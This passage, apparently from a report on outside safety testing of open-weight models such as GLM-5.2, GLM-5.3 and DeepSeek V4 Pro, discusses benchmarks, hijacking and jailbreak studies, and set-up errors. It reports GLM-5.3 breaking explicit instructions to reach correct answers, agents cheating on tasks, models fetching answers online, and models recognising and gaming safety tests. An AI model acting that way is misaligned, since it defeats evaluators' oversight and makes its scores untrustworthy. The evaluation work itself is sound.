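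These findings affect how people should interpret earlier scores and how much freedom they should give the model. A company that stopped reading after CAISI's assessment would know that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking, but not that it had broken explicit instructions in order to reach correct answers.

A first result can also be wrong. Japan's institute initially measured GLM-5.3 at 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. It had expected GLM-5.3 to score higher. When it checked the logs, it found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that ran and graded its code, so it scored zero on those tasks regardless of what it had written. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the test program handled the model's reasoning. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, and GLM-5.2 rose to 3.37. The institute could not tell how much each change had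 contributed.

It published the corrected result on 30 October, 77 days after the launch. If it had released the first figure in August, readers would have wrongly concluded that Z.ai's new model was much worse at writing exploits than the old one. The risk of such errors is greatest in the first days, when testers have little experience with a new model and few other results to compare with their own.

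### Teams that assess models within days

To shorten the lag, some AI safety researchers propose that an existing organisation keep a team of one to three people ready to assess leading models soon after release. The idea arose because OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.4, a closed model, covered the Thinking version but not the more capable Pro version released the same day. Pro probably uses the same weights with more computing power when it runs, so the omission may be less serious than it first looked. But the researchers think such a team would also be useful for Chinese open-weight models. A more ambitious version of the team would design new tests, examine models' internals for signs of deliberate underperformance, and explain the results to policymakers.

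The Kimi K3 assessment and the early tests of GLM-5.2 show that outsiders can produce useful results in seven to nine days. Computing need not be the main obstacle. Japan's institute put the cost of running all 41 ExploitBench tasks on GLM-5.3 at $679, with a total running time of about 74 hours. Some tests cost more, and the proposal's team once spent $6,000 by accident when it ran a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper version it had intended. A funded organisation could afford either sum for a major release.

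Skilled people are harder to supply. A team of three can run tests it has prepared in advance, but it would struggle to install a very large model, check the settings, investigate odd scores and cover several kinds of danger within a week. Testing the model after malicious fine-tuning takes longer, and a team that skipped this would probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do. The team would do better to publish a few results marked as preliminary and then test the model further, as UK AISI planned to do with Kimi K3. It should also check its installation by comparing its scores with the developer's published ones, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

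Even a result on the seventh day comes too late to influence the release of a model like GLM-5.2, whose weights were public from the start. Evidence can arrive before the weights are published only if the developer tests the model itself, gives outsiders early access, or launches the hosted service first and waits for outside results.

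## How much of a safety report's ground do outside testers cover?

Outside results can replace only the parts of a safety report that testers have examined, however quickly those results arrive. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers general capability, hacking, resistance to agent hijacking, and safeguards. The first assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 covered only hacking.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

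To compare GLM-5.2 with older models, CAISI combined the scores of 35 models on 15 sets of tests into one scale. It used item response theory, a method from human examinations that gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and puts the model's chance of solving the task at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). When θ and δ are equal, the chance is 50%. On CAISI's scale, another 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, raising a 50% chance to about 91%. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

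A single scale lets CAISI compare models that did not take all the same tests, but it hides large differences between subjects. The table gives some of the separate scores, in per cent.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
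| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Writing exploits for known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed American models on mathematics and science questions but much worse on programming and hacking. On hacking alone, CAISI rated it about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and judged it probably the strongest open-weight model of its time.

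In its hijacking tests, CAISI ran the model as an assistant in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of malicious task and hiding place. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program to invent and refine new attacks for one of the tasks. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. Z.ai had published nothing about hijacking, so people who relied on its reporting missed a result in the model's favour.

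The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when CAISI added the best of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. But it never refused during the ten exploit-writing tasks, which didn't state a criminal purpose. On sensitive biological questions, it complied more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so wrong instructions could score as high as correct ones.

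### The five heads of a safety report

Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI added a great deal. But CAISI covered only some of the five topics in a typical safety report.

| Head | What CAISI supplied | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capabilities and behaviour | Scores for mathematics, science, programming and hacking; resistance to hijacking | Ability to help with biological weapons; cheating, deception and other signs that people could lose control of the model |
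| Training | Nothing | Data, filtering and methods |
| Safeguards | How often the model refuses, with and without known jailbreaks | What Z.ai trained it to refuse, and any filters on Z.ai's own service |
| Reasoning behind release | Nothing | Z.ai's view of the risks and its grounds for accepting them |
| Known incidents and limits | Weaknesses that appeared in the tests | Incidents, and weaknesses that Z.ai already knew about |

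CAISI drew on its own tests and Z.ai's published scores, so it could not report what both left out. The report's background section covers Z.ai's founding, stock-market listing and 2025 revenue of $105 million, but not how Z.ai trained the model or why it released the weights.

The first row also has a gap that CAISI could have closed. GPQA and another of CAISI's science tests include biology, but a high score on their exam questions is weak evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. CAISI tested the model only with its trained-in refusals in place, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

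### A count across 186 models

Finding out what outsiders usually cover takes more than one assessment of a prominent model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 developer reports published at model release with 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 came from developers that tested their own models alongside their rivals'.

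The team looked for seven kinds of social impact and scored each from 0 to 3 for detail. A source scored 0 if it contained no evaluation and 1 if it mentioned one only vaguely, for example by stating that the developer checks for bias. It scored 2 if it gave concrete results without much explanation, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test properly and put its results in context. The team scored costs more leniently, giving a point for technical details, such as chip type, from which a reader could estimate the cost.

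| Dimension | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

One outside study can contribute many results, because each model it tested counts separately. About half of all the outside results concern sensitive content.

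Developers averaged 0.77 for detail and outsiders 2.64, but these averages exaggerate the difference. A developer scored zero for every dimension that its release report left out, while outsiders received no zeros for the models and subjects they never examined. Those zeros make up 873 of the 1,302 scores for release reports. The release reports alone average 0.56. The published figure of 0.77 seems to be higher because it includes tests that developers reported later, sometimes more than a year after release. Without the zeros for omitted dimensions, the average for release reports is about 1.7. Where developers reported something, they still scored about one point lower than outsiders.

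Reuel and colleagues' search method also favoured outsiders. They searched for papers with words such as "toxic", "fairness" and "carbon", and kept only the peer-reviewed results. A paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test more fully than a release report that gives the subject a paragraph.

Reuel and colleagues scored whether people had reported evaluations and in how much detail. The scores don't measure whether the methods were sound, which the researchers left for later work. They warn that a bias test might consider only men and women and so miss harm to everyone else. Such a test could still earn a 3 if its designers documented it well.

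The study also leaves out the dangers that take up much of a frontier developer's safety report. The team found joint evaluations by developers and bodies such as UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because subjects such as biosecurity fall outside the study's seven dimensions. The outsiders' figure of 2.64 is therefore not evidence that they cover hacking, weapons or loss of control equally well.

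### Whether openness made a difference

In their appendices, Reuel and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of openness from those of the developer, its type of organisation, its country and the year. Openness had a clear effect on only one of the seven dimensions, detail on financial costs, where reports on open models had roughly twice the odds of a higher score (a log-odds ratio of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.20). The estimate for environmental costs was similar, at 0.61, with a 96% probability that the true effect was above zero. For the other five dimensions, including bias and privacy, the data were compatible with no effect.

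The team attributes the difference on costs to stronger transparency norms around open models. The scoring may also have contributed to it, since a developer could earn a point by naming its hardware.

The regression only indirectly tests whether open weights attract outside testers, because it pools developers' reports with outsiders' and predicts how detailed a report is, not how many people tested the model. But if public weights led to much fuller reporting on bias or privacy, both of which outsiders can test for, the regression would probably show some sign of it, and it shows none.

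Public weights let outside testers run a model on their own hardware and measure the power it draws. Of the 216 outside results on Alibaba's ten models, all open, 18 concerned environmental impact. None of the 184 outside results on Anthropic's nine models, all closed, did. But public weights don't guarantee such results, since DeepSeek's five open models had 66 outside results and none on environmental impact. To estimate the environmental impact of training, outsiders usually need the developer to disclose how much computing it used.

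Moderation labour, which means labelling training data and screening disturbing material, often for low pay, is the clearest case of a subject that outsiders cannot cover by themselves. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned it, and Reuel and colleagues found no outside results on it. Nobody can work out from the weights how many people labelled the data, which countries they worked in, or what they earned.

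Many developers choose to report little on these subjects. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on evaluations, half of them at companies. One said that such tests often run only if they help sell the product, if they affect business measures, or "if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid because they don't want to look bad. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest release in the study.

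For most of these models, readers would lose little information about bias or privacy if the developer published no report, because the existing report contains nothing on either. They would lose more about labour and the cost of training, because a minority of developers report something on these topics and outsiders have few other ways to learn about them.

### Hacking

Outsiders test open-weight models for hacking skill more than for any other dangerous ability. CAISI, UK AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, Irregular and Anthropic had all published results from hacking tests on GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 by the end of October 2026.

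Independent rankings also measure how well models attack and defend software. BB Arena runs models as autonomous agents against 100 simulated websites and software interfaces, and counts a target as solved only when the agent has proved all four stages of an attack. By late November it had tested 31 configurations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 22 targets solved, followed by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash with 21, while the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, launched an index for defensive work in September. The index combines three sets of tests of how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities, and its launch partners include IBM and Nvidia.

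Hacking is convenient to test. A computer can check whether an exploit worked, so testers don't need experts to grade the answers, and testing on a simulated target harms no one. Security firms and their customers also have a direct interest in the results.

Whether a model complies with dangerous requests is separate from how skilled it is. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, published a test of compliance that covered only open-weight models, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, covering hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 models, in an environment without internet access.

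On average, the models complied with the request in about 15% of runs. The figure ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. With five tries at the same request, the average rose to 28.8%. Models that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words. In 29.5% of cases, a model that eventually refused had already taken some action. A test based only on questions and written answers would miss this, and few safety reports for open-weight models contain anything comparable.

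### Biology and chemistry

Outsiders also often test for biological and chemical misuse, but they usually measure whether a model refuses, not what it could do if it complied.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, holds reports on 78 models and results from 17 sets of tests. Gray Swan has tested the safeguards of 54 models against requests for help with biological weapons, and the same number for chemical weapons. Each score is the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 2.9% for biology, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 6.2%. The scores don't measure whether a model's help would be useful. Gray Swan's totals also combine open and closed models, so they don't show how thoroughly anyone has tested the open ones.

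The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures refusals too. It combines five sets of tests and rewards a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subject, so that a model can't come top by refusing everything. The launch chart showed 26 of 56 models. The first version covers harms that almost everybody condemns, including offensive hacking, abuse of children, self-harm, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Artificial Analysis left several subjects for later versions, including deception, flattery, bias, leaks of personal data and malicious use of tools.

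It ran the open-weight models on its own machines without extra filters, as many people who download them would. But it left their trained-in refusals in place, as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2, so its scores do not show how much dangerous knowledge an attacker could reach by removing those refusals.

Developers of leading closed models have tended to test that knowledge more directly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that most frontier developers publish tests related to chemical and biological misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, for example, included long questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, virology problems with images, and questions about faults in laboratory protocols and the practical know-how that scientists rarely write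 down. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

Outsiders do some work of this kind. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises a project that scores models separately for capability and safety. The project found open-weight and closed models broadly similar, except that open-weight models scored notably lower on biological risks. But outsiders face obstacles here that they do not face when testing for hacking. Some of the best questions are private, and computers can check an exploit more easily than they can check whether a laboratory procedure would work. A full test might need specialists to mark the answers, and publishing the dangerous details could cause harm.

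### Loss of control

Outside testers test least often for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. In Gray Swan's tracker, the main measure of this risk is how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Only 20 models have a score, compared with 54 for biological safeguards.

Outsiders can find related behaviour in other ways. Irregular, for example, found that GLM-5.3 reproduced memorised code against explicit instructions. Anyone with the weights can look for cheating or deception and study the model's internals as it cheats or deceives. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and the most revealing episodes may have happened during training or inside the company.

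METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* depends heavily on information from inside the developer. METR wants assessors to study incidents there, check whether training has hidden evidence of worse behaviour by teaching the model not to show it, and judge whether agents working inside the company could do serious harm without anyone noticing. Testers who have only the weights can start to check for hidden evidence, but they have no way to study the incidents or judge the risk from internal agents.

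Some developers already test for these risks themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for solid evaluations of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against the people who run them. Anthropic's models are closed, so its reports don't help fill the gap for open-weight models.

### Models that nobody tests

Testers choose well-known models. This makes sense for any one tester, because a popular model can do more harm and a result about it will reach more readers. But it leaves many models with hardly any outside scrutiny.

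Outside testing can cover a narrow range of models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, and includes no Chinese open-weight models. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two models resisted, and the other two could be broken for less than $300 each. Gray Swan's tracker is much larger, but the number of results still varies by model, with 16 for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. In early December, its four newest reports were all on closed models.

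Many open-weight models come in several sizes, and a result for one size may not hold for another. A small model may contain less information about viruses but be easier to manipulate. Reuel and colleagues counted sizes released together as one model, so their figures for developers cannot show whether a report covered each size separately. They also left out models fine-tuned for a particular use. People other than the developer also compress and fine-tune open-weight models, creating more versions than any group of testers could keep up with.

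The original developer can't test every later version either, and a safety report normally covers only what the developer itself released. But the developer can estimate how dangerous later versions might become, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

The gap is widest for small and little-known developers. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders focused on American models, followed by Chinese ones, and attributed this mainly to the models' popularity. Their own search favoured visible models, so the true imbalance may be greater. At least ten developers in their sample had just one outside result each. Eight of them had published the weights of their only model in the study, so anyone with suitable hardware could have tested it.

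For some of these models, the developer had written nothing either. Genmo scored zero on all seven dimensions, and outsiders supplied a single result, on environmental costs. G42's release report, by contrast, gave concrete results on bias and sensitive content and some technical details relevant to costs. The only outside result on its model concerned sensitive content. If G42 had published no report because anyone could test its weights, readers would have had only that one result.

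## How reliable are the outside tests?

An outside test result can replace a developer's only if readers can trust it at least as much. Competent testers can also disagree. DeepSeek's own scores showed V4 Pro matching American models about two months older. UK AISI put it five months behind the best closed models on short hacking tasks, and CAISI put it about eight months behind overall.

### Two institutes and one model

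Both institutes looked for an older closed model that did about as well as V4 Pro and counted the months between the two releases. CAISI matched V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches it with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but reports a worse result on a long attack against the simulated company network used in the Kimi K3 assessment.

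| | CAISI | UK AISI, short tasks | UK AISI, simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model had to do | Nine sets of tests in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning | 70 tasks, each needing a particular hacking skill | A 32-step attack |
| Limit on effort | Up to 1 million "weighted" tokens on the hacking and programming tests | 2.5 million tokens per attempt, five attempts | 100 million tokens per run, ten runs |
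| Result | Similar to GPT-5 | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 |
| Gap | About 8 months | 5 months | More than 7 months |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of task. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4 Pro and was not the strongest hacking model even then, so UK AISI's network result is close to CAISI's overall figure. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. UK AISI also can't tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

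The institutes also used different statistics. UK AISI compared average success rates, while CAISI used item response theory to give each model a single score. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means Opus 4.6 had roughly three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points either way, but it does not account for how the score might have changed with a different choice of tests.

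Converting points into months adds further uncertainty. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out about two months apart, but their scores differ by 261 points. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* argues against drawing one continuous trend, because closed models pull ahead whenever a laboratory finds a new method and open models then catch up.

The institutes agreed more closely on GLM-5.2. In UK AISI's short tasks, the model's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, as CAISI had found with different tests.

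### Private tests and the criticism of CAISI

V4 Pro looked roughly level with the best American models on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics contests and on one of its two science tests. But it scored lower than Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract-reasoning puzzles (46% to 63%), and on the programming test PortBench (44% to 60%).

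CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, and it used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders may have seen. Private questions are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, so a good score on them is better evidence of skill. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and finds open models eight to ten months behind on the private ones, almost twice the gap on the public ones. But some of its private tests were not fully private, and some of the older scores came from developers.

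In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire notes that in its technical paper, DeepSeek acknowledged shortcomings in the model's reasoning and its work as an agent.

Brand and Lambert (2026) give the most detailed criticism of CAISI's figure in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They trace most of V4 Pro's low score to three tests. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check it. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public rankings. It also ran only some of the 285 hard hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest of the score statistically. Such an estimate works well only if the puzzles that are hard for other models are also hard for V4 Pro.

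These three tests may have made up half of V4 Pro's overall score. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight and divided each subject's weight equally among its tests. V4 Pro took only one hacking test and one abstract-reasoning test. If CAISI applied this weighting to the nine tests V4 Pro took, those two made up a fifth of the score each and PortBench a tenth, while each mathematics contest made up a fifteenth.

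Brand and Lambert prefer an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which uses similar statistics on a different set of tests. It shows open models three to seven months behind closed ones since DeepSeek R1. But they object to both measurements because the testers ran each model inside a simple program that lets it issue commands until its budget runs out. Programmers use fuller tools such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in them. Brand wrote most of this criticism. Lambert also finds the tests imperfect but believes closed models lead by more than Brand thinks. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Lambert objects to any single number because it hides which abilities the models have.

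CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, so it cannot have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them, and it marked the hacking score as an estimate. It also ran every model with the same kind of program and the same budgets. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well each model would do in the tools that suit it best. By July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the tests behind its overall scale, without giving a reason.

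### Errors in the set-up

Someone who downloads a model has to build a working system around the files, and mistakes at this stage usually make the model look weaker than it is.

Outside testers must first choose which version of the weights to run. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory the weights require but rounds them, which can change the model's answers. CAISI chose this version because Z.ai appeared to use it for its own customers. The two Z.ai results that CAISI reproduced, on GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics contest, were also a check on the effect of the rounding. They are good evidence that the model could still reason, but weaker evidence that its refusals were unaffected.

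The software that runs a model and its tests can introduce much larger errors. Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench with three settings wrong, and the model got less than a tenth of its corrected score. CAISI warned that the choice of host might also change results, especially for safeguards and resistance to hijacking, so tests through Z.ai's service or another company's might not match those on CAISI's own servers.

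Independent measurements can be close when the settings are right. On the same 41 ExploitBench tasks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. The Japanese institute's corrected score was 3.37 points out of 16, or about 21%, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI put GLM-5.2 at 24%.

Prompts can affect results even in a mathematics test. Z.ai supplied a prompt that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence as a percentage. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored within about two points of each other on each of the three contests. A tester who left out the prompt and got scores 5–10% lower for GLM-5.2 could have reported a clear American lead.

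CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', and CAISI says its token budgets, prompts and agent program probably explain the difference. A token budget limits how long a model can work. CAISI counts written tokens in full, distinct tokens read at 23%, and all tokens sent to the model, including repeats, at a further 2%. In PortBench, it allows a million of these weighted tokens per task. A model that writes 400,000 tokens, reads 600,000 distinct ones and receives 10 million in all, because the conversation is sent back to it at every step, uses 400,000 + 138,000 + 200,000 = 738,000 weighted tokens.

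To check whether its own token limit affected the results, UK AISI repeated the short hacking tests with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks. The open models still matched the same closed ones. But UK AISI made no special effort to find prompts or tools that suited the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated what they could do.

Other errors make a model look more capable or safer than it is. When CAISI reviewed records of 40 hacking puzzles, it found that GPT-5 had obtained the answer from the internet in three cases and o3 had in one. It found none for the DeepSeek models. Testers could avoid published answers by using undisclosed flaws, but one evaluator said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

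A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models within a few months. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Good behaviour when a model suspects this is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

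### What testers need from the developer

CAISI relied on Z.ai for the prompt and the reference scores, and also followed the company's recommendations on how much text the model could handle, how random its answers should be and how much reasoning it should do. For V4 Pro, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA Diamond score.

Without published scores, a tester who gets a poor result can't easily tell whether the model is weak or was installed incorrectly. The Japanese institute became suspicious only because it had reason to expect a better result from GLM-5.3. So if a developer left out its test scores because it assumed anyone could reproduce them, outside testers would find it harder to do so.

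This is an argument for publishing instructions and some reference scores, which a developer could do without writing a full safety report. Z.ai did roughly that with GLM-5.2. But the scores CAISI used as a check came from science and mathematics. Z.ai had published none for hacking, refusals or hijacking, so CAISI could not check those parts of its assessment against the developer's results. When a developer reports its safety tests in detail, including the prompts and settings, outsiders can use the report to find mistakes in their own tests as well as in the developer's.

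### Tests that leave the refusals in place

CAISI called its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on misuse because it sought harmful help only through prompts. An attacker who has the weights can also remove the model's refusals, so the danger is at least as great as these tests show and may be much greater.

How much refusals lower a model's score depends on the subject. They hardly affected the hacking tests, so removing them would probably have changed those scores little. V4 Pro occasionally declined one of UK AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past this by rerunning it, and GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks. In biology, where GLM-5.2 did refuse some requests, a test with the refusals intact may leave much of the model's knowledge hidden. To find out how much, testers would have to remove the refusals or use malicious fine-tuning, and then judge whether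 the answers were correct.

A low rate of compliance with harmful requests can reassure a company that plans to run the model unchanged and worries about its own customers, but it is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do with the same weights.

### Two studies from security firms

Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products, measured how often eight open-weight models from eight companies gave responses that broke their safety rules. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues describe sending each model 1,024 separate harmful prompts, then trying to get such responses through conversations that usually lasted five to ten turns.

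| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success with a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Average | 13.1% | 64.2% |

The main finding, that conversations get past refusals far more often than single prompts, holds for every model, but the exact figures are less reliable. Chang and colleagues say that conversations succeeded two to ten times as often, but their own figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5. They report 499 conversations "across all models", which would average about 62 per model. Yet they report a 94.78% success rate for one model on only some of its conversations, and no sample of 62 or fewer can produce that percentage.

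GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, both conducted the conversations and judged whether they succeeded. Cisco acknowledges that its results may include errors in both directions and that others may not be able to reproduce them. It drew the single prompts from a private collection, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the study exactly.

Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's low rate to Google's emphasis on safety, and the high rates elsewhere to developers that put capability first. They inferred these priorities largely from the developers' own technical reports, so here too outsiders relied on developers' documentation. The explanation is also uncertain because Gemma 3 1B has about a billion weights and the Llama model has 70 billion, and Cisco left the effect of size for later research.

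Cisco ran the tests with its own product, AI Validation, and says the findings should inform readers about "the value of professional AI security solutions". It also recommends the kinds of filtering and monitoring that security companies sell. Cisco therefore has a reason to report high attack success rates, but one of its results has some outside support. Chang and colleagues say their single-prompt result for gpt-oss-20b was broadly consistent with OpenAI's model card, where the model refused 96% to 98% of jailbreak attempts. OpenAI had a reason to show that the model resisted attacks, so agreement between the two is better evidence than either figure alone.

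The newer *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares those three open-weight models with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8 on harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, protection of secrets and faithfulness to source material. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned it from the firm Superagent, which first used established public tests and then had another AI model, GLM-5.2, search for weaknesses and adapt its approach to each model. Superagent counted a weakness only if it appeared again on a second run and passed two reviews.

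| Model | Public tests, out of 100 | Adaptive tests, out of 100 | Attempts that found a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

A company that looked only at the public tests would have thought Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron almost as safe as Opus 4.8. The adaptive results are a useful warning, but the exact scores are imprecise. Each of the five subjects had only about 12 attempts per model, so one more finding would lower the subject's score by about eight points. The attacking model's attempts also differed for each target, and would differ again if Superagent repeated the study.

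Superagent reached all four models through hosted services, so it did not use the published weights. Opus 4.8 had Anthropic's system-level safeguards, while the open-weight models had few or none. Ubicloud suggests that these safeguards explain most of the difference, but calls this an interpretation that the study did not test. The comparison therefore shows how the services behave for customers, but can't show whether Opus 4.8's weights are safer.

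Superagent also counted harmful material in a model's written reasoning, even if the final answer was a refusal. Many of the worst findings against V4 Pro and Nemotron were of this kind. A developer that shows less of its model's reasoning gives testers less to examine.

Ubicloud recommends adding guardrails built for the particular model, and suggests that Ubicloud could help close the gap this way. A second conflict of interest is that Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, helped conduct and write the study, in which Opus 4.8 came first. Ubicloud disclosed this and most of the other limits. Neither this study nor Cisco's measured what the open-weight models could do with their refusals removed.

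### The testers' interests

Government institutes have interests too, although they don't sell filters. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and almost all the open-weight models in its public assessments come from China. When it found Kimi K3 weaker than the leading American models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as proof of American leadership. CAISI also chooses tests that matter to its government. For example, its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking includes a "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment score", which developers would be unlikely to publish about themselves.

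The direction of any bias is hard to predict. A government might prefer low scores for Chinese models if it wants to show its own companies ahead, or high hacking scores if it wants to restrict those models. CAISI's published results don't consistently serve either purpose. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models, and measured GLM-5.3 as better at writing exploits than Z.ai had claimed. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, agreed with CAISI about GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

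A developer's interests are easier to predict than an outside tester's, because the developer wants its model to look capable and safe. Its favourable results need checking, but an admission of weakness is strong evidence. OpenAI, for example, had no commercial reason to exaggerate when it reported that gpt-oss invented facts more often than o4-mini.

Non-profit testers have drawn criticism for their funding. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of 12 organisations that calls for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of its members share funders and board members and have leaders who used to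 work at AI companies. These ties might incline testers to look for catastrophic dangers first, or to go easy on former colleagues. Bak-Coleman gives evidence about money and careers but does not identify a wrong test result.

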